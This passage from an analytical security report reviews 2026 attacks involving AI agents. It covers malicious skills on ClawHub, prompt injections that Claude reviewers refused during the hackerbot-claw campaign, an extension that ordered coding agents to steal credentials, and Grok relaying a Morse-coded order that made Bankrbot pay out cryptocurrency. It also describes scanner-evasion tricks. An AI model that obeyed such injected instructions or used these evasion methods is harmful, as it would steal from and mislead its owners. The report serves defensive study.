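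Tenable found no sign of bulk compromise, which is useful evidence against the most dramatic accounts of Moltbook, because a compromised agent that reposted an attack or advertised a scam would have been visible on the site. It is weaker evidence against quiet theft, because an agent could send a password to an outside server and go on chatting without anyone reading the forum noticing. The researcher acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether agents were hacking one another, and even harder to tell which accounts were agents.

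### Who wrote the posts

For a few days after Moltbook's launch, outsiders could take over any account on the site. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the problem, and 404 Media reported it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Wiz, which found it independently, explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that the website's code contained a key to its database. Such a key is normally safe to publish if the database restricts what each visitor can do, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions.

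Wiz could read the keys to every account, as well as private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. It could also edit other people's posts, and changed one to prove it. An attacker could therefore have inserted a prompt injection into a popular post by a well-known agent, and the public record would have shown that agent as the author.

Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January. Within two hours, Moltbook had blocked access to the account keys, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44 UTC on 1 February. All of Riegler and Gautam's sample dates from before then, as do the posts by Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Wiz doesn't report that anyone used the flaw maliciously, but questions the integrity of every post, vote and score from that time. According to Li, Moltbook reset all the keys before it reopened on 3 February, which would have made any stolen ones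 useless.

People could still post with their own agents' keys after the database was closed, so it remained unclear whether a person or an agent had written a given post. In early February, Moltbook added a test meant to let only agents post, but 10a Labs notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model.

Li tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. For each account with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A low ratio means the account posted at regular intervals, as an agent on a schedule might. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these accounts as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5), 54.8 per cent as influenced by humans (above 1), and the rest as unclear.

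This method is reasonable for a large group but can't identify the sender of a particular attack. A spam script that runs every ten minutes looks autonomous. An agent that checks in regularly but posts on a random quarter of its visits would score about 0.87 and fall into the unclear group. Li's sample also included only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts, because most had posted too little.

The posts on Moltbook can therefore support claims about agent-to-agent attacks under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one.

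### Exposure and compromise

An agent is exposed when hostile text reaches it, and compromised when it does what the attacker wants against its owner's interests. The Moltbook studies measure how much hostile text was available, which can be used to estimate exposure. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromise, and Manik and Wang did not know whether agents carried out the instructions they read.

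Multiplying the number of malicious posts by a laboratory success rate, such as AgentWorm's 63 per cent, would not reliably estimate how many attacks succeeded. That rate depended on conversations and retries that an attacker doesn't get with a forum post, and nobody knows how many agents read each post.

Most of this evidence shows only that hostile content was *posted*, the first outcome stage. Some replies show that an account *read* the post, but a lack of replies doesn't mean that no agent read it. In *Agents in the Wild*, 55.1 per cent of posts had no comments, and agents may have read many of them.

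Evidence that agents *acted on* a post is much weaker. A reply that appears to comply may be a joke, a template or a false claim to have finished a task. Some actions, such as following an account named in an injection, would leave public traces, but fake votes and linked accounts make these hard to interpret. The visits in Zenity Labs' link campaign are better evidence.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also found 572 strings resembling secret keys, posted by 101 accounts. Any working keys put their owners at risk, but the keys may have been invented or cancelled. An agent can also reveal a key by mistake, without being attacked.

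Public data rarely shows harm, but cryptocurrency is a partial exception because many payments are public. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses on Moltbook, 3,529 of them with confirmed transaction histories. Investigators could trace money sent to an attacker's address, but the payment record alone wouldn't show whether it came from a deceived agent or a person making an ordinary purchase.

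Copies of a hostile post on Moltbook don't by themselves show that victims passed it on, because one operator with 136 accounts can produce the same pattern as a worm that has captured 136 agents. Distinguishing the two would require the agents' own logs, or at least reliable evidence that the accounts belonged to different people.

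## Malicious skills in shared repositories

A malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public repository, only has to look useful enough for an agent's owner to install it. In February 2026, security companies that searched ClawHub reported between 71 and 1,184 malicious skills. They searched on different days and used different rules for what to count, but they often found copies of the same few skills.

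### Reconciling the audits

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his OpenClaw agent for the earliest full audit of ClawHub, *ClawHavoc* (2026). The agent went through all 2,857 skills then available, and Yomtov validated its findings. They classed 341 (11.9 per cent) as malicious and attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February. The campaign was probably slightly larger, since three of the other six skills sent Mac users to the same server.

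Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17 per cent of the skills analysed in the first week of February were malicious, but gives no sample size. Its figure could differ from Koi's because the two analyses were a few days apart. Bitdefender counted 199 malicious skills from an account called sakaen736jih, which is missing from the list of skill authors in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), last updated on 3 February. If all 199 appeared after Koi's audit, adding them to Koi's figures gives 540 malicious skills out of 3,056, or 17.7 per cent.

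Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* gives the largest count, 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts up to 5 February. This total covers every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those moderators had already deleted, and may count new versions of a skill separately. It doesn't show how many malicious skills were available on any one day. After the clean-up, 3,498 skills remained.

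The smallest number comes from the security company Straiker, whose *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) reported on 17 February that around 5 per cent of the skills analysed were malicious or in a grey area. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* gives the counts as 71 overtly malicious and 73 high-risk skills out of 3,505, together 4.1 per cent. That total is close to the number of skills Antiy CERT found after the clean-up, so Straiker probably examined ClawHub at about that time, when the biggest batches had already gone. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account still online, and if Straiker's sample included them, they made up most of its 71 overtly malicious skills.

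Koi updated its own count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Its count had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen to 7.7 per cent. The 824 looks like a running total that includes removed skills, so the malicious share of skills still online was probably lower.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published a much later snapshot in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, which both help to screen the repository. On 31 May, ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3 per cent) as malicious. That is about a fortieth of Koi's first rate, but the review used a different test, and moderators had been deleting malicious skills for months.

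| Audit | Date in 2026 | Counted as malicious | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 skills | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 packages ever listed | Not given | Not given |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 skills | Over 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Straiker, in SecurityWeek | Published in February | 71 skills, plus 73 high-risk | 3,505 | 2.0%, or 4.1% with high-risk |
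| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 skills, by automated verdict | 67,453 | 0.3% |

Later papers have mixed up some of these figures. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes over 800 malicious skills as roughly 20 per cent of ClawHub, and *SkillGate* (2026) gives the same percentage for the total of 1,184. Koi's 824 was 7.7 per cent of the skills it scanned. Antiy CERT's figures imply about 26 per cent, if moderators removed only malicious skills and every package was a separate skill. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes Koi's 824 to Bitdefender and presents 1,184 as a later total, although Antiy CERT published it 11 days earlier.

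All these counts make the attackers look more numerous than they were. Koi's 335 ClawHavoc skills fall into 15 groups of near-copies, and OpenSourceMalware lists 28 versions of one "auto-updater" from a single account, hightower6eu. Two accounts supplied 90 per cent of the packages that Antiy CERT counted. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts and had two researchers check each skill. Two of the accounts had published 81 per cent of the skills.

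### How ClawHavoc worked

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, according to Antiy CERT, and on 31 January seven accounts published 386 of them. They were disguised as tools that OpenClaw users might want, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and connections to Google's office software. Some had names one letter off from "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

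A typical skill came with 500 to 700 lines of plausible documentation. A section with a heading such as "Prerequisites" listed an extra program as required. Windows users received a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub. The password, printed beside the link, kept automatic scanners from looking inside. Mac users received a command to paste into the Terminal, or a link to a page that contained one. The command was encoded to obscure its purpose, and it downloaded a script that then downloaded the malware.

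The Windows program could record keystrokes. The Mac program was usually a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, private files and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, then sends them to the attacker.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake Yahoo Finance skill that no antivirus engine flagged, because the file held only instructions and the malware was elsewhere. VirusTotal had by then examined 314 skills from hightower6eu and found all of them malicious. It also found many skills that were carelessly written but not malicious, with excessive permissions or secrets left in the code. An audit that counted both kinds would report a much higher rate than one that counted only malicious skills.

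### Whether people or agents were the target

Most of ClawHavoc was an attack on people, distributed through an agent repository. The documentation was written for someone who could choose between Windows and Mac instructions, visit a web page and paste a command into a window. Once running, the Mac malware displayed a fake prompt for the computer's password, which normally only a person could supply. It stole the same kinds of data it steals from people who have never used an agent. Antiy CERT compares the method to ClickFix, an older fraud in which a web page persuades visitors to "repair" their computer by running a command.

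Some researchers describe the same skills as attacks on agents. Unit 42 writes that the false prerequisites instructed the agent to fetch and run the malware, and Guo and colleagues write that the agent "is induced to install" the missing program. This could happen, since an agent that can run commands may treat a prerequisite as part of its task. But neither source gives a case in which an agent belonging to a member of the public installed the malware on its own, and the audits don't separate infections caused by a person from those caused by an agent.

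A later campaign targeted human readers more directly. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reports that an attacker posted a command falsely presented as a fix in the comments under popular, legitimate skills. An agent could install one of those skills without seeing the comment. The malware came from a server linked to ClawHavoc.

ClawHavoc therefore wasn't an agent-to-agent attack in most cases, even under the broad definition. Its victims did lose things their agents depended on, such as keys to paid AI services, which a thief could then use at the owner's expense.

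### Skills that work through the agent

A few skills on ClawHub, including three of Koi's 341, needed no false prerequisite. One, called rankaj, posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its secret keys and sent the contents to the attacker. The other two searched a betting market as advertised, but a line hidden in the working code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. Bitdefender describes a supposed backup tool that looked through OpenClaw's folders for private keys. In these cases, the attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything, because the agent only had to use the skill for its stated purpose.

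Skills that try to manipulate the model are also rare. Prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected, although a few tried to change the agent's identity, its sessions or the order in which it obeyed instructions. This may be because code is more reliable than persuasion. Guo and colleagues had a language model write thousands of malicious skills and tested them on a coding agent in a sandbox, allowing up to three rewrites after a failure. They confirmed 94.5 per cent of the skills with malicious code and 75.8 per cent of those with injected instructions. The second figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the injection and refused, so the gap in success was larger than these figures suggest.

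Unit 42 found five harmful skills unblocked on ClawHub between February and May 2026. Two of them made money from an agent's ordinary abilities. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

The skill money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a link that earned the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time to steer the agent towards the products that paid the highest commissions.

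An owner who asked their agent for the cheapest way to send money abroad would have received what looked like the agent's own judgement. The harm came from the hidden conflict of interest, so it is much harder to detect than a stolen password. Commission links themselves are common on comparison websites, and a product on the list might have been a good choice. Unit 42 doesn't report how many people followed the advice or what it cost them.

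The other skill, letssendit, had agents send cryptocurrency to a wallet that its operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers might mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand and push up the price, and the operator could then sell.

Unit 42 calls this a documented case of an attacker using a network of agents for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders inflate a price and sell to latecomers. Its evidence is strongest on how the scheme was supposed to work. It doesn't say how many agents took part or how much money was collected, and it gives no record of the operator's sales. The agents didn't need to deceive one another, since each took its instructions from the same skill. Some owners may have joined willingly, hoping to profit.

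### The bob-p2p case

The case closest to an agent-to-agent attack combined a skill on ClawHub with a persona on Moltbook. On Moltbook and X, an account called BobVonNeumann presented itself as an AI agent. A ClawHub account called 26medias, which Somalkar and Regalado attribute to the same operator, published two skills. One, runware, offered image generation and seems to have served mainly to make the publisher look credible. BobVonNeumann recommended the other, bob-p2p-beta, to agents on Moltbook.

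The skill was presented as a marketplace where agents could buy access to each other's services. Its instructions had the agent store the private key to its owner's wallet in plain text, buy a token called $BOB and send all payments through the operator's servers. Anyone who can read the stored key can spend what is in the wallet. Somalkar and Regalado judged the token worthless, and a service that rates cryptocurrency risks put the chance of a scam at 100 per cent.

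They describe one operator and two of the 144 malicious or high-risk skills that Straiker found. This evidence is much narrower than their claim that this route from agent to agent is "already being widely exploited". They also list fake personas as a separate kind of exploitation, but document only one, BobVonNeumann.

The attacker was not an autonomous agent either. Somalkar and Regalado argue that a person must have created the wallet, rented the servers, launched the token and registered the developer account. They say the persona was a way to hide that person's identity. The case therefore fits the broad definition of an agent-to-agent attack but not the narrow one.

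The sums involved were apparently small. All existing $BOB tokens had a combined market value of about $2,400, which suggests that agents didn't rush to buy them. Victims may have lost more than that, since the price could have been higher earlier and the operator might also have stolen money from wallets. One of the two payment servers was offline and the other listed no services for sale, so an agent that installed the skill would have found nothing to buy there. The token's stated creation date, 1 December 2024, is almost a year before OpenClaw's first release, so unless the date is wrong, the operator didn't create the token for this campaign.

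Somalkar and Regalado traced a payment from the token's creator to the wallet linked to the servers, so the same person probably controlled both. The founder of an honest project who paid for its servers would leave the same trace. Several faults they found in the code, such as unprotected keys and no safeguard for payments, could also come from bad programming. The instruction to buy a worthless token makes fraud the more likely explanation, but Somalkar and Regalado don't show the skill sending a private key to the operator.

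The claim about victims is the weakest part of the case. Regalado told SecurityWeek that agents installed the skill and that the compromise then spread through "automated agent collaboration" without further human involvement. Neither account names a victim, counts installations or identifies a transaction from a deceived agent's wallet. Token purchases on Solana are public, so investigators could have looked for such transactions, but they would still have had to show that an agent made them. The public evidence establishes that the operator posted the attack, but not that any agent acted on it or that one captured agent recruited another.

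Zenity Labs' link campaign got visits from Moltbook by similar means, which makes the route more believable, but Zenity Labs didn't ask agents to install a skill or hand over a wallet.

### Why downloads are not victims

Many reports give download counts because they lack victim counts. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads for the 354 skills it counted from hightower6eu, or about 20 per skill. Antiy CERT reported 14,285 for the 60 packages it found still online, or about 240 per package. Manifold, another security company, reported about 9,800 for ClawSwarm, a group of some 30 skills that addressed agents directly. That is roughly 330 per skill.

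Attackers can inflate download counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) states that ClawHavoc's operators did so to place their skills above legitimate ones, and O'Reilly had used the same method in his harmless test on ClawHub. Several security companies also audited the whole repository, including hundreds of near-identical skills, so some of the downloads surely came from them. One person may also download a skill several times, or download it and never use it.

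Installing a ClawHavoc skill didn't infect a computer until a person or the agent carried out the false prerequisite. If half of the 14,285 downloads Antiy CERT reported were genuine, one in ten of those led to the malware being run, and security software stopped it half the time, there would have been about 357 infections. If only one in 100 led to the malware being run, there would have been about 36. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates. A rankaj-style skill, which steals data as soon as the agent uses it, would compromise a much larger share of the computers it was installed on.

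Skills can also become malicious after publication. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from 7 August, reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs found that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. People who downloaded a copy before attackers added the code were at risk only if they updated or reinstalled it.

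Bitdefender said it had detected "hundreds" of cases in companies, but these were detections of OpenClaw itself, not infections. But people whose passwords were stolen often don't know how it happened, so the lack of a victim count isn't evidence that there were few victims. Unit 42 found a server from the first campaign still in use more than three months after the campaign was disclosed, so its operators evidently thought it was worth keeping.

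### What the screening caught and missed

When ClawHavoc began, the account-age rule was ClawHub's only restriction on publishers. The Hacker News reported that Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded by letting signed-in users flag skills, with a limit of 20 active reports per user. Moderators also deleted many skills by hand. According to OpenSourceMalware, copies of most of the deleted skills remained for a time in OpenClaw's public GitHub archive.

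OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* explains that VirusTotal also uses a Gemini model to read each skill and summarise what it would do. ClawHub approves skills that seem harmless, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. Steinberger acknowledged that the scanning was only "one layer" of protection and couldn't catch every prompt injection.

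ClawHub's system, ClawScan, now combines VirusTotal's result with other scans and information about the publisher, and uses a language model to reach the final verdict. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help. Its scanner, SkillSpector, looks for risks in a skill's instructions and permissions, which antivirus engines tend to miss.

All five skills that Unit 42 reported got through ClawHub's screening before that announcement. Two of them, published on 17 May, used a false prerequisite much like ClawHavoc's to install Mac malware. ClawHub passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third skill, omnicogg, placed 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The two financial skills were hard to detect because a recommendation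 or a payment is only harmful in context. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

Koc and colleagues found that the three scanners rarely agreed. At least one flagged 35,600 skills in the May snapshot, but all three agreed on only 468. VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent of the skills with a final verdict of malicious, and SkillSpector only 7 per cent. No scanner had flagged about a quarter of these malicious skills; ClawScan rejected them because of other information. Koc and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to use several scanners, since each examines a different part of a skill. Removing one could therefore leave a large gap.

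A language model made nearly all of ClawScan's decisions, and Koc and colleagues caution against using them to estimate how common malicious skills are. The 206 skills rated malicious include tools banned for helping users evade websites' defences, even if they don't harm the person who installs them. ClawScan rated another 25,504 skills, or 37.8 per cent, as suspicious, which means that users should review them before installing. One was a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, which had ways to receive commands that its description didn't properly disclose. Users may well start to ignore warnings that appear on more than a third of the repository's skills.

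A scanner's record against past attacks can be misleading. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal's detection rate varied by 66 percentage points depending on which set of malicious skills they tested it on. It ranked near the top on skills collected from the internet, most of which belonged to one well-known campaign, and near the bottom on their more varied test set. The best specialised scanner detected 98.4 per cent of skills with malicious code but did much worse on skills that used prompt injection.

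### Later in 2026

The 31 May snapshot is the latest of these counts to cover all of ClawHub, which was by then more than 20 times as large as when Koi first audited it. On 22 June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) described skills published under official-looking names, a variation on ClawHavoc's misspelled names.

Attackers have also spread malicious skills outside ClawHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with imitations of popular skills for coding agents. The imitations installed malware through a genuine, signed program, which helped the malware look trustworthy. On 26 November, the security company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make of an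 existing project, so the total is again a poor measure of the number of attackers or victims.

Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them using a stolen access token. So at least one developer's credentials had been stolen, though not necessarily by a skill. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, a separate directory, where it had passed three independent security audits.

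## Reported attacks on deployed agents

Three incidents from 2026 have better records of what happened after the attack began than Moltbook or ClawHub do. In late February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent, began attacking software projects and tried to manipulate AI systems that worked on two of them. In May, an X user got xAI's chatbot Grok to post a message that made a trading bot, Bankrbot, pay out cryptocurrency. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

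All three reported attacks affected live systems whose owners hadn't agreed to a test. They differ in who was behind them and what happened to the agents involved.

| Incident | Sender | Target | Furthest stage against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw, AI reviewers | Probably a person using a language model | Claude-based agents at two projects | Read, then refused |
| hackerbot-claw, editor extension | The same | Developers' coding agents | Posted |
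| Grok and Bankrbot | A person, with Grok as relay | Bankrbot | Harm, later mostly reversed |
| Hugging Face | Agents that chose their own steps | A company's servers | None, though agents recruited each other |

### hackerbot-claw and the build scripts

Many GitHub projects run automated jobs, such as tests or formatting, whenever a stranger proposes a change to the code. A job becomes dangerous if it runs code from the proposal, such as a modified script, while it has access to a token that can alter the project. An attacker can then change the project without a password or a maintainer's approval.

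*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published on 1 March for the security company StepSecurity, was the first detailed report on the campaign. Most of the attacks exploited jobs of this kind. At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the attacking account added code to a script that checks the quality of proposals. The first four attempts failed, but the fifth and sixth ran, and the sixth sent the attacker a token that could be used to change the project's files. At akri, the attack succeeded with one added line in a script. At a Microsoft project and a Datadog project, the account hid commands in the name of a branch or a file.

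The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. The account stole a powerful access token there and used it 19 minutes later to deface the project's front page. The attacker also made the project private and deleted years of published releases, 97 of them by the count in Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security. (This is Eilon Cohen, not the Cohen who worked on Morris II.)

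These were conventional attacks on software. The jobs ran whatever they received, so no one had to persuade an agent. The attacks show what an attacker with AI assistance can do to badly configured projects, but they aren't agent-to-agent attacks under either definition.

#### Why the counts differ

Sharma's article gives three different totals for the projects where the attacker ran code (at least four of seven, five of seven, and at least six), probably because some cases are doubtful. Four is the safest figure, because the evidence is good for awesome-go, akri, Trivy and Datadog. At Microsoft, Sharma infers success from a step that took over two and a half minutes when it should have been almost instant, but Cohen calls the result unconfirmed. At RustPython, the system began to process the hidden command, but an encoding error stopped it.

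Datadog, which sells monitoring software, later published its own report, *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. They used GitHub's activity log for the attacking account and counted 16 proposed changes, two issues and eight comments, across nine repositories and six organisations. Sharma counted at least 12 proposed changes and seven repositories, and doesn't mention the two issues, which the account opened in an eighth repository, Datadog's main one. Neither report identifies the ninth.

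They also disagree about how quickly Datadog fixed the flaw. Sharma gives nine hours and Cohen more than 12 and a half, while Datadog's timeline shows about 11. According to the timeline, Datadog's separate AI system for detecting malicious changes raised an alert 33 seconds after the first one arrived, but the vulnerable job had already run the hidden command at 17 seconds. That command failed, but a second version worked 18 minutes later. It let the attacker add a harmless file change on a side branch, while Datadog's other restrictions protected the main code.

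### Four attempts on AI reviewers

The account also made four attempts to manipulate an AI agent by prompt injection. Each time, the agent read the hostile text and refused.

The first two were at Datadog on 27 February, about two hours after the attack on its build scripts. When someone opens an issue in Datadog's main repository, an automated job uses Claude to identify which team should handle it. The account opened two issues about 15 minutes apart. One contained instructions to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue, and the other contained instructions to add a team with the attacker's name to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. No such team existed, so the change wouldn't have given the attacker any access. Both issues also included a request for a short story about hackerbot-claw.

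Claude described the issues as attempted manipulation and continued its normal task. The injected text referred to specific rules in the job's instructions, so whoever or whatever wrote it had evidently studied the target. Cohen describes the issues as decoys, perhaps for reconnaissance, but the text that Hamsen and colleagues published was clearly written to control the agent.

The other two attempts targeted ambient-code on 28 February. The project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review proposed changes. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions before it starts work. The attacker proposed a change that replaced this file, and the review job loaded the replacement. The new instructions were to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval.

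Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and warned the maintainers not to merge the change. Twelve minutes later, the account tried again with a milder version that presented a similar request as a consistency policy. Claude refused that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

The attempts at ambient-code were a harder test than those at Datadog, because the hostile text was in a file that the agent normally follows. AgentWorm usually succeeded when it exploited the same kind of trust by editing OpenClaw's rules file. But it attacked different models, and its captured agents could keep sending messages to their targets.

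Two safeguards protected ambient-code. Claude refused to carry out the attack, and the project's review job let it read proposals and post comments but not change files. Even if Claude had obeyed, it couldn't have altered the front page. It could still have posted the false approval, so its refusal mattered for that part of the attack. Sharma and Cohen, however, both present the refusal as the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack outright.

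### What four refusals can prove

Four refusals out of four sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with a high success rate. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of four refusals in a row is

(1 − p)⁴

At a true success rate of 10 per cent, an attacker would fail four times in a row about 66 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, it would still happen 32 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 5 per cent only when

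p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The four refusals rule out only success rates above about 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker would have to fail 59 times in a row to lower that limit to 5 per cent.

The attempts probably weren't independent either. One attacker made all four, in two pairs, and both attempts in a pair targeted the same agent. All four encountered a version of Claude. If the second attempt in each pair was almost certain to end like the first, there were effectively only two trials, and the limit rises to about 78 per cent. Four attempts are too few to show that the true rate was low, though this doesn't mean it was anywhere near 78 per cent.

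Larger tests give a better idea. Hamsen and colleagues quote estimates for three of Anthropic's models:

| Model | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

The Opus figure comes from the model's system card, where Anthropic describes its safety tests. These are all older models, so the figures are useful for interpreting an attack from February 2026 but not as estimates of current rates. None of the figures is for Sonnet 4.6, the model used at ambient-code.

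As a rough conversion, if every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 0.24 per cent of the time against Opus 4.6 and about 8.4 per cent of the time against Haiku 4.5. Haiku would then refuse four attempts in a row about 70 per cent of the time, so four refusals are too few to distinguish a fairly resistant model from one about 35 times as easy to fool. They are still useful evidence that some deployed agents recognise a real attack, which a laboratory test can't show.

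### Whether hackerbot-claw was an autonomous agent

The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma accepts this description and writes that AI agents have begun to attack other AI agents. Whether the incident fits the narrow definition depends largely on this description, which came from the attacker. The attacker also used the profile to ask for cryptocurrency donations, but neither of the two wallets listed had received any.

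Cohen looked for independent evidence. The summary of the analysis calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously, but the final assessment is that a human operator chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, and used a language model to write the malicious code and handle the rapid retries.

Much of the evidence for autonomy concerns speed. The timing shows that much of the campaign was automated, but not that a model decided what to attack. In one case, the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project. At awesome-go, it stole the token 11 minutes after a successful test. But an ordinary script can upload a prepared change in seconds, and a person can rewrite a few lines of code in 11 minutes.

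The evidence for a human is also indirect. All the targets were prominent projects with a suitable weakness. About half an hour after the Trivy token was stolen, the account began updating its public profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, perhaps to attract less attention. The account was active during two regular periods each day. Someone also appears to have started 10 of the 69 recorded runs of the profile's update job by hand, although a program can send the same start command.

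Cohen's final assessment fits these facts better than full autonomy does, but only the operator's prompts and logs, which nobody has published, could settle the question. The four attempts on AI reviewers, which failed, therefore count under the broad definition, but under the narrow one they are a doubtful case of an agent carrying out a person's orders.

### An extension that gave orders to coding agents

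The campaign included another attack on agents, which could have affected many more people. The attacker used the token stolen from Trivy to obtain Aqua Security's credentials for publishing a code editor extension, then released a malicious version under the company's name.

According to Cohen, the extension looked for five coding agents on the developer's computer, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It started any it found, hidden from view and with their permission checks turned off. It then gave them about 2,000 words of instructions disguised as a compliance investigation. The agents were to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them out by every available channel, supposedly because the law required it. A later version was meant to use a simpler method, saving the stolen information in a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account, which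 would have looked like ordinary work to a network monitor.

Cohen found no public repositories with the name the later version was supposed to use, which is some evidence that this version had few or no victims. The earlier version used other channels, so the search is not evidence of how many victims it had. Aqua Security removed the extension, and there is no record of how many people had installed it or what their agents did.

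Cohen writes that coding agents in these permissive modes carry out such orders without judging whether the claimed authority is real. The analysis reports no test of this, and the refusals at ambient-code give reason to doubt it. Switching off permission checks removes requests for human approval, but the model can still refuse an order. The extension is good evidence that an attacker tried to turn developers' agents against them, but not that any agent complied.

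### Grok and Bankrbot

The attack on Bankrbot is the clearest known case in which hostile text passed through one deployed agent and made another cause a real loss. Bankrbot trades cryptocurrency in response to ordinary messages on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

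CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack of 4 May 2026 in four steps:

1. The wallet acquired a Bankr membership token, which widened its power to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained an instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it and posted the result as a public reply addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB, a small cryptocurrency, to the attacker.

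The sources disagree about the first step. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership token already in the wallet. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an article for the AI security company Giskard, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* both report that the attacker sent it there. If the second version is right, a stranger could increase the wallet's powers by sending it a token.

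The wording of the attack is also uncertain. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original message, which had been deleted, so the evidence that it used Morse code comes from other people's posts at the time. The payment is much better established, because the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain and Bankrbot reported it.

#### How much was lost

CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and Rivera Campos at $150,000 to $174,000. The recipient sold them soon afterwards. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said 80 per cent of the funds were returned and the rest would be discussed with DRB holders. Some reports described the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. On those figures, the unreturned part was worth about $30,000 to $40,000.

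Rivera Campos writes that the money came back only after DRB holders had found out who the attacker was. Blockchain payments are normally final, so an attacker whom nobody could identify and pressure could probably have kept everything.

This evidence is stronger than that in the bob-p2p case, where nobody has identified a payment from a deceived agent. These tokens could also be sold, unlike the money in the staged markets. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated database entry, accordingly classifies the case as an incident with realised harm.

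#### Why it was a relay

Grok was tricked into relaying the order. It responded to a puzzle as a helpful chatbot normally would, and the attack did not require it to understand that its answer would move money. Bankrbot carried out the harmful action, but it also followed its ordinary rules, since the order came from the account that controlled the wallet. An identity check would have passed because the reply really was from Grok.

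Google's agents for its development kit had the same weakness. Lisichkin called that flaw the first practical case of its kind in a production system, but the theft from Grok's wallet had happened on the live service a month earlier.

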